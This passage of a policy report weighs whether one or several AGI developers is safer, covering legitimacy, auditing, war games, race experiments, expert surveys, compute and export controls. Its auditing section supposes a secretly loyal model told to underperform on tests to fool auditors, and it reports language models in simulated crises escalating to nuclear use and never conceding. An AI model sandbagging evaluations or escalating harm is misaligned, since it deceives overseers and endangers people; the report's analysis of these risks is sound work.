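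Another objection was that concentrated human power matters only if humans still control the AI. If they are likely to lose control, the quality of the first project matters more than the number of projects. But merging projects does not guarantee that the first one will be good, and the case for one careful developer can depend on a political appointment. One commenter stopped writing a similar analysis because he expected the incoming Trump administration to appoint somebody who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

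Davidson and Hadshar disagreed with people who think a merger is inevitable and so want to design one now. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit, although competition might push prices down. A government can also be heavily involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. The US government's current programmes look more like partnerships than mergers. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the Genesis Mission as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and national laboratories. It also says that America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win.

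### Whether good aims would make it legitimate

OpenAI's founders worried about one-man control long before they had a system that could support it. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by a professor of political economy, quotes a 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk, during discussions about the company's structure, that it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

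One critic has compared a single AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts anyone who uses it. The comparison supports two objections. The first is that taking overwhelming power is wrong even if the owner then uses it well, because other countries, organisations and people suddenly live by the owner's permission, as a slave does even under a kind master. By contrast, it is legitimate to persuade people to share one's values or to gain influence by selling them things they want.

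The second objection is that so much power could make its owner behave worse. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who have about as much power as they do. Someone who no longer needs anybody's cooperation loses that reason to behave well, and a ruler with AI in place of soldiers and officials would need other people less than any past ruler did. A project expected to become all-powerful would also attract people who want such power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* similarly predicts that competition for the top position will favour the ruthless.

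A robot coup clearly seizes power rather than earning it, but the distinction is less clear for a company that simply outsells everyone. Every sale could be voluntary, and the company might still end up able to dictate to governments. The critic also admitted to presenting only one side. A single project might be inevitable or the best option available, and several projects could collude. The critic asked, more modestly, that anyone who decides to build a single project first acknowledge what is wrong with it and search seriously for alternatives. Someone convinced that the alternative is extinction could accept all this and still go ahead.

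### Naam's case for many AIs

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, rejects the idea that safety calls for fewer developers. In a November 2026 interview, he called concentration of power the greatest risk and argued for giving as many people as possible access to capable AI (Naam, 2026, *Plural AI*). He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing his family's stories of how its government lied to people.

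Naam first argues that AI is an information technology, more like the printing press than nuclear weapons. In 1501, Pope Alexander VI declared that the Church had to keep full control of printing because presses could spread evil as well as useful books. Naam thinks the Pope was right to fear for his own institution, since Martin Luther soon used the press to break the Church's monopoly. He concludes that people in power tend to call a technology too dangerous for the public when it is mainly dangerous to themselves.

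He also thinks broad access helps defenders, because people who run websites and infrastructure need capable AI to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. He expects cyberattacks to get worse for a while, because attackers adopt new tools faster, but thinks software defenders will have the advantage in the long run. He thinks that even if models stayed closed, several companies selling access would be much safer than one, and that open-weight models would make a monopoly even harder to achieve. He would like developers to use their AIs to check each other's AIs.

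In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam puts the burden of proof on people who want a single controller. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. A reader replied that diversity is not automatically good, and gave a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample.

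History is good evidence that concentrated power is dangerous. If anything, the danger is greater with advanced AI, because past tyrants needed millions of people to cooperate and someone who controls such AI might not. History is much weaker evidence that misaligned AI is not dangerous, because earlier technologies, such as the printing press, could not pursue goals of their own.

Naam has said he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Aaron Scher, who wants as few draws from the urn as possible, already believes this about future systems, so he and Naam differ mainly over whether it is true, not over the value of freedom. Waiting for evidence is risky, because open-weight models cannot be recalled if the evidence arrives after a dangerous one has spread. Naam's condition also leaves out a person who uses an otherwise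 obedient model to make a pandemic. His answer to misuse is that every technology has done damage, and that the proposed controls could themselves lead to totalitarianism.

Shapira and his guest Craig Kaplan also debated whether many AIs would restrain one another, in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. Kaplan puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 per cent. He believes that giving millions of people a personal superintelligence would cut it below 1 per cent, and that networks of AIs checking each other's work could cut it below 0.01 per cent. He and Shapira largely disagreed about whether peaceful AIs could survive beside a single "Caesar" that wanted to conquer the universe. To cut the risk from 10 per cent to below 0.01 per cent, a network would have to fail in fewer than one in a thousand of the cases that would otherwise be fatal. It could easily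 fail more often than that if many of its AIs shared the same fault.

Naam's plural world may also be unable to last or govern itself. *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that more capable AI has so far required more chips, data and electricity, which pushes development towards ever larger data centres. Naam's argument relies partly on open-weight models that follow a few months behind the leading ones. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* reports the writer Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate local actors, set boundaries and intervene when something goes wrong. Some authority would therefore still need enough power to stop a dangerous developer, but not enough to dominate everyone else.

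### Whether a single project could be held in check

Several countries could limit a single project by controlling it together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, described a version of this in an interview with Rodriguez. In his version, countries would agree on limits to AI development, verify compliance with checks built into computer hardware, and democratically choose the values of the few superintelligent systems. He put the odds of a good future of this kind at roughly 25 to 30 per cent.

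Joint control has practical weaknesses. The country that hosts the computers might seize them. Requiring unanimous approval for each new system lets one cautious government prevent a reckless step, but requiring it for a pause lets one reckless government prevent the pause. The governments in a coalition may also lack their citizens' consent, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to get it.

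The countries left out might see little difference between one country owning superintelligence and two sharing it. *The perpetual technological cage* predicts that if the United States and China built it together without major international reform, they would offer other countries some money and technology but use force if necessary to stop them building their own. Unlike nuclear treaties, which limited access to a weapon, this arrangement would limit access to the means of inventing new technology.

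Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code behind it. Different teams should control different stages of development, and the project should store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places so that any later tampering can be detected. Courts, legislators and preferably allied governments should oversee a merged project.

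Auditing is difficult because auditors need an independent way to understand a system more advanced than any they have. A leader could order a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it. In their note on merging, Davidson and Hadshar asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. *AI-Enabled Coups* offers a partial answer. Some checks, such as contract terms between a company and a government, need both sides' consent to change. Many leaders might also seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent some coups. But the safeguards have to be in place before the project gets far ahead. In September 2026 the US government was relying on cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised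 the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The third approach is to have one project train the models but let many others use them. The project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then license its models to companies that would adapt them and compete for customers. Davidson and Hadshar also suggested making a leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Buyers would be about a year behind if it grew tenfold a year and about a month behind if it grew tenfold a month, but the gap in capability would be about the same. The rule therefore limits how much stronger the leader can be, even when self-improvement is fast.

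Even with wide access, a responsible project would not sell the public a system that designs weapons, yet exclusive use of such a system would help someone stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors, government safety institutes and more than one branch of government, each of which would watch how the others used them. This keeps the number of holders small without reducing it to one, but it fails if the same president can appoint or dismiss the heads of all these bodies.

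Access to the best AI systems is also less secure when only one company sells them. A company with rivals sells its best systems because it would otherwise lose customers, while a monopoly sells them only as long as its rules require it or its owners choose to. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) says that users of AI services already have "no exit and no voice", and recommends systems that let people take their data and leave. Being able to leave helps users much less if the only alternatives are a year behind.

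## What war games, experiments and expert surveys show

The most direct test would be to have people play a simulated race with two developers and then with five, under otherwise identical rules. The war games and experiments on AI races have instead kept the set of rivals fixed and varied something else, such as the penalty for carelessness or the crisis the players face. They can still test some assumptions behind the mathematical models, such as the assumption that a developer takes more risks when it falls behind.

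### War games

In a war game, people play governments or companies in an invented crisis, and a moderator decides the results of their choices. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about AI races, players represent states such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home of the most advanced chip factories, more likely, and the two nuclear powers were soon on the brink of conflict. The players chose to block the exports themselves, which suggests that well-informed people can find such a step attractive early in a race. The moderator introduced the higher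 risk of invasion, so it is evidence only of what the people running the game thought plausible.

Two sessions of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project come closer to a controlled comparison. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about extinction. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried power, while the American companies behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AI systems won easily. A player who took part in both thought that China had much less leverage than the United States. The contrast supports the view that it matters who is ahead as well as by how much, since the careful country succeeded only when it was also the stronger one. But there was only one session of each kind, and the player who acts for the AI systems draws the systems' goals at random, so luck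 may explain part of the difference.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run far more games with a narrower range of roles, in which players advise the US president. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, covering nine AGI crises. They took more than 1,400 player hours, or an average of at least 13 players per session. Girven described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

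RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it already has AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended on what they feared. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first AGI would bring an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

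The game suggests that a president's advisers might give weight to how bad it would be to come second, which also heavily affects the results of the simple two-country models. The players had to decide without knowing whether the American company's claim was true or whether China could keep to its timetable. But nobody played China, so the game could not show whether China would have accepted an understanding or used American restraint to get ahead. It also began with a Chinese crash programme, so it could not show how often the United States would be the first to start a race. Six runs would in any case be too few to estimate how often governments would race or cooperate.

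Some of RAND's other scenarios are about who can use a powerful system once it exists. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members while criminals used a single government-backed model, the fictional FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. One model was enough for widespread misuse, but only because the designers wrote the scenario that way. After a scenario about biological risks, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Infinite Potential* that the US government monitor the spread of AI capabilities. These exercises can help officials find gaps in their plans, but they give no estimate of how much the danger grows with each additional holder of a powerful system.

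### A race game with real players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play the two-company race game described earlier, in which unsafe rounds bring faster progress but risk a setback that wipes out everything a player has earned. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338 people.

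The prize is 100 points, and players who tie share it. Each player also earns between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round, depending on what both players choose. A player who always plays unsafe faces the maximum risk of a setback, which the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who plays unsafe in half the rounds faces half that risk. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback.

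These rules give the following expected earnings, in points, for a game of nine rounds, the average length:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

When the risk is 10 per cent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is little reason to be careful. When it is 90 per cent, two reckless players lose nearly everything. But at every level of risk, a player gains a lot from a single unsafe round against a careful rival, because it wins the whole prize with only a small chance of a setback.

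Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and expected people's general appetite for risk to predict how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held, and people often played unsafe even at 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han chose the analyses behind the findings in the paper's title after seeing these results, so those findings are more likely to reflect chance. The clearest pattern was that people played unsafe more often after their rival had done so. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of playing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

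The evidence that a lead makes people careful is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step that player was ahead. This result is barely statistically significant, and isn't significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates suggest slightly more unsafe play the further ahead that player was. Some leaders may therefore use their lead to be careful, while others who got ahead by taking risks may keep taking them. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

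The experiment also leaves out the harm a careless developer does to others. People might be more careful if they could ruin others, or less careful if they bore only part of the damage, as Gan's labs do.

Every game had two players, so the experiment did not test whether people would behave worse with four rivals. They might, because players tended to answer one unsafe move with another. If a third of players start with an unsafe round, someone with one rival faces an unsafe start a third of the time, while someone with four rivals faces at least one 80 per cent of the time. Unsafe play could spread quickly if people copy their most reckless rival, but extra players might make little difference if people copy what most rivals do.

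Running the game with five players would be easy, but deciding what to keep the same would be harder. With a single prize of 100 points, a typical player's chance of winning falls from a half to a fifth. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, found that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win. A larger prize would partly compensate for the lower chance, but it would also change the amount at stake. Keeping the prize fixed seems closer to the policy question, since a new AI company normally competes for a market that others already want. The experimenters could also give one player a head start of one or three steps, to separate the effect of the lead from that of the number of players.

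### Language models as rival leaders

Researchers can run many more simulated crises with language models than with people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, 329 turns in all. The crises were over issues such as alliances, scarce resources and regime survival, not AI development. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

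At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both did in 95 per cent of them. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the game's random accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. When a model backed down, it only reduced the level of violence.

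Deadlines changed how some models played. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other models and seldom crossed the tactical nuclear threshold. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in every game and won 75 per cent of its matches. Claude won every match without a deadline but only a third with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

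A government that expected a rival's AI to become unbeatable by next spring would also face a deadline, so the result gives some support to the earlier worry that a long lead could provoke a preventive attack. Payne's evidence for this is indirect, because the games with deadlines also involved different crises, and he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the crisis.

Models are also doubtful substitutes for people. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and were strongly affected by how the scenario was presented. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, although earlier research found that the values in models' answers can vary with the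 language of the prompt. The escalation rates are therefore poor forecasts of what presidents would do, though they would matter more if presidents came to rely on such models for advice.

Payne's games always had two sides. Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal that researchers have also used to test AI, has seven, but its rules fix that number too. *agi multi agent alignment simulation*, a preliminary project posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, put AI agents in a race whose mechanics drew on Payne's study. The project reports that the agents cooperated more when they communicated more. But its rules made every agent tell the truth about its actions, whereas real developers could lie, so the result offers little help with checking whether a rival has really slowed down.

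### What experts expect

In a survey, researchers can ask directly about the real world, but the answers are only opinions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in each round. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their minds.

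The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. "Catastrophe" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. They made one estimate assuming business as usual and another assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

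Under business as usual, the average estimates were 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics (an AI race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems) and 18.0 per cent for power centralisation. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 12 to 22 per cent and 12 to 25 per cent, overlap so much that the difference means little. With mitigations, the estimates fell to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics but only to 11 per cent for power centralisation.

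The experts apparently think it is easier to make a race safer than to stop power from concentrating. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger reductions might partly reflect higher starting points, which leave more room to fall. That can't explain this contrast, because power centralisation started slightly higher and fell less. One expert explained the difference by saying that the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical measures do little to change.

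This gives only weak support to people who would rather regulate several developers than merge them, because the experts never compared a world of five developers with a world of one. Each expert rated only the risks within their own expertise, so the two estimates may have come from different people. The description of mitigations was deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined modest safety standards while another imagined strict limits on the largest companies. "Power centralisation" covered unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the seizures of power that worry Davidson and colleagues. The same disaster could also count under both headings if a race ended with the winner in control of everything.

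The percentages are also much higher than forecasts of extreme disasters. In forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Most events that would count as catastrophes in the Delphi study would leave nearly everyone alive. A comparison of racing with concentration might have a different result if it included only outcomes from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or permanent dictatorship.

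An informal poll came closer to comparing one power with many. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers in 2026 whether "multipolar" worlds, those with many powers, would lose to competition more than 90 per cent of the value that would otherwise survive. One respondent who agreed as strongly as the scale allowed thought even this understated the problem, because such worlds would be much more likely to produce enormous suffering. The statement still mixes several comparisons, since somebody could accept it and also believe that a single power would probably be a tyrant, which would leave very little value to preserve.

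The voters were forum readers who chose to answer the poll, and people who already worry about catastrophic AI are probably heavily overrepresented among them. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh first put their next round of questions, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026), to a panel of 14 researchers and planned to compare the panel's answers with the readers'. The comparison might reveal differences between the groups, but the panel was not a random sample either. Respondents' opinions may also not be independent of the other evidence. One respondent defended the claim about multipolar worlds by citing models of AI races, including the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, so counting both the vote and the model would count some of the same evidence twice.

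## How many organisations can train a frontier system

By the end of June 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had each had the world's highest-scoring language model at some point. Four other companies were at most about eight months behind, and at least seven more could train a large model from scratch. These figures count only developers, not anyone who might download or steal a finished system.

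### What a frontier training run needs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. It also gives "speculative" estimates of 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, both from the summer of 2025. It gives no estimate for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so outsiders don't know how much computing power it now takes to reach the frontier. Estimates do exist for some open-weight models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026, less than half as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

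Analysts count chips in "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Assuming each H100-equivalent does 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, well below its peak, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three months would take about 4,200 of them, and training Grok 4 would take about 214,000. These figures cover only the final training run. If developers use most of their research computing for experiments, as OpenAI apparently did in 2024, they need several times as many chips.

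The chips need buildings and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data center in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and a company may run many jobs at one site at once, so the largest site does not show the size of the largest training run. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

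Costs have grown just as quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a cost of at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4. Data centres now cost billions. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of Huawei's 170-megawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, New Carlisle would have cost about $39 billion, though the two sites use different chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, expects revenue of about $130 billion in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. A developer can rent computing power instead of buying it, but still needs revenue or patient investors to pay for it.

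Data seems to be less of an obstacle for general-purpose models than for specialised ones. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026, but models have kept improving during that year. Know-how is harder to obtain than data, because spreading one training run over many thousands of chips is difficult engineering and companies have become secretive about their methods. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies.

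SpaceXAI's results suggest that chips alone are not enough to train a frontier system. Its Colossus 2 is the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, yet its Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-2026, below the best models from four Chinese developers with far less hardware. Meta's results suggest that a rich company that falls behind can recover quickly. Its Llama 4 Scout, one of the smaller models in its family, scored 131 in April 2025, when the best models were near 147. A year later, its Muse Spark scored 155.

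### Three ways to count

The table sorts developers by the most demanding of three tests that they pass.

| Test | United States | China | Europe | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has had the top score on Epoch's index since March 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | – | – | 3 |
| By the end of June 2026, had matched the best score of eight months earlier | Meta | Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu | – | 4 |
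| Has its own large general-purpose model | SpaceXAI | DeepSeek, Meituan, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi | Mistral | 7 |

The eight-month test is looser than it may look. The best score at the end of October 2025 was GPT-5 Pro's 150.5. By mid-2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.4) and models from Zhipu (152.7), Alibaba (153.2) and Meta (154.6) had passed that score, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had missed it by less than a point. A six-month test would raise the required score to 154.7, which only the three leaders would meet, with Meta missing by about 0.15 points. The margin of error for a single model is several points, so the difference between three and five members in the second group deserves little weight.

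The third row is a minimum, because the table names only eight Chinese developers, while NDTV reports a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in which ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026. The table includes Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, based on its own claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model. Mistral, a French company, is the only European entry. Epoch lists a Mistral model from August 2025 but gives it no score.

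Other indexes rank the companies differently. In September 2026, a rival index from Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. Moonshot has also been at the frontier on a narrower test. In July, its open-weight Kimi K3 took first place on a widely watched leaderboard for one kind of programming, which The Wire China calls a first for a Chinese model.

The choice of test matters a lot if more developers mean more chances of disaster. At the urn example's 5 per cent risk per project, the total risk is 14 per cent for the three leaders and 51 per cent for all fourteen developers. The lower figure applies if only the most capable systems are dangerous. If the leaders' current systems turn out to be dangerous, the total risk will reach the higher figure once the developers in the third row can build equivalent ones.

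### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 had the top score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. Epoch AI found that their median time at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, after GPT-4, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, which is true of models but not of companies, because a developer's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then o1 led for 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. In the scores for August 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI lost the lead only once, to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days.

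The median stay is therefore a poor measure of how much time a leader has to spare. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. No other company beat GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro came out, 103 days after GPT-5's release. If OpenAI had wanted to use its lead for safety work, it would have had more than three months instead of two, measured by when a competitor overtook GPT-5.

Some changes of leader in the index may not reflect a real difference between models. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. A later edition of the index revised the scores slightly and put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Each model's uncertainty range runs from about 158 to 170, so the scores are too close to show which is better. Epoch counts any increase as a new leader, and says that counting only statistically significant increases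 would moderately lengthen several stays at the top.

### Systems the public cannot see

A ranking of released models reflects when companies chose to release them. On 20 December 2024, three days after releasing o1, OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3. Customers could not use o3 until 16 April 2025, and o1 led the ranking for most of that time even though OpenAI already had o3.

Outsiders cannot be sure how far a company's best internal system is ahead of its best public one. Epoch lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematicians, but gives no scores for either. The gaps could grow if AI begins to do more of the research, because a company might then gain more from using its best system than from selling it. Suppose two companies release equally good models in June, but one is already using a better system internally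 that the other will not match until December. The companies would look tied to the public, even though one was six months ahead.

Large sites are harder to hide than models. Epoch finds them through satellite images, planning documents and company announcements, but its survey concentrates on sites that will draw roughly 100 megawatts or more, and Epoch says smaller ones are harder to find. The 4,200 chips in the DeepSeek example would need less than 10 megawatts, even if they used as much power per chip as Huawei's site. It would be difficult at present to conceal a project at the very frontier, but not one that is a year or two behind.

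### Rising costs at the frontier, falling costs behind it

Training a frontier system is getting more expensive, which reduces the number of developers that can do it. Since August 2024 the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a company that built the largest site and then stopped would have less than a tenth of the record capacity after two years. At the same time, any fixed level of performance is getting cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

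Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this growing efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance requires less money over time, so more actors can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given sum of money buys better performance, which helps the richest developers too. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs.

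In one illustration, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the other two have moved on to something better. If budgets stay the same and all three benefit equally from the improvements, their order never changes.

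How long the small actors have to wait depends on the rate of improvement, and the estimates vary widely. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power needed for image recognition halved every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold improvement per year. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use threefold but also list an estimate of tenfold. Chips have added to this by doubling their performance per dollar about every two years. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today. The cost of matching it later would be:

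| Yearly improvement in algorithms | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $280 million | $79 million | $22 million | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | $240 million | $56 million | $13 million | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | $71 million | $5 million | $350,000 | 1.7 years |

After three years, a medium-sized company could afford to train the model at the slowest rate, and a well-funded research group could at the fastest. But at the threefold rate, the original developer, still spending $1 billion, could train a new model with 76 times as much effective computing power. A rival with $10 million could use a hundredth of that computing power, the same fraction as at the start. The access effect has therefore increased the number of actors who can build the old system, but not the number who can train a frontier one.

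The leader's budget will probably rise above $1 billion. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large investors double their spending on training every two years. If the rival's budget stays at $10 million, the first doubling would lengthen the time it needs to match a new frontier model from 3.2 years to 3.7. Leaders may also keep their best algorithms secret, which would widen the gap further.

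The wait may be much shorter in practice. Eight and a half months after GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same with about a seventh of the computing power. At that pace, the computing power needed for a given score would fall 15-fold in a year. The comparison is fragile, because the computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative and DeepSeek may have had help from the outputs of stronger models. It also compares two different developers, and one may simply have been more efficient than the other.

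The leaders lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has barely improved them since. There is no sign of such a ceiling for general-purpose AI, but particular dangerous uses might have one. A system either can or cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a rival's better system does not make that ability less useful to a terrorist. The access effect matters most for dangers of this kind, because they grow with the number of holders. The performance effect matters more for a takeover by force, which depends on being stronger than everybody else.

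Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can begin by overseeing a few companies, because the largest developers will usually reach a dangerous capability first. They say governments should use the time before others catch up to prepare defences, perhaps with the help of the leaders' better models. In the example, a government worried about developers with $10 million would have between 1.7 and 3.6 years, but much less if a leader published its model weights or had them stolen.

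### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It allows some sales of Nvidia's older H20 and H200 chips but has never allowed sales of the more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without saying why, that it had stopped shipping the H20 and H200 to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

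A day earlier, the US government had issued a rule against two ways around the controls. One is smuggling chips through other countries. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes an American indictment alleging that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies. The other is renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, as Chinese companies do in Malaysia, for instance. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres with American chips have to check their customers more carefully.

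According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but 18 per cent of its power supply, so it gets roughly 40 per cent as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does.

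China will struggle to replace the missing chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. By then, it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which together give Nvidia about a hundred times as much computing power.

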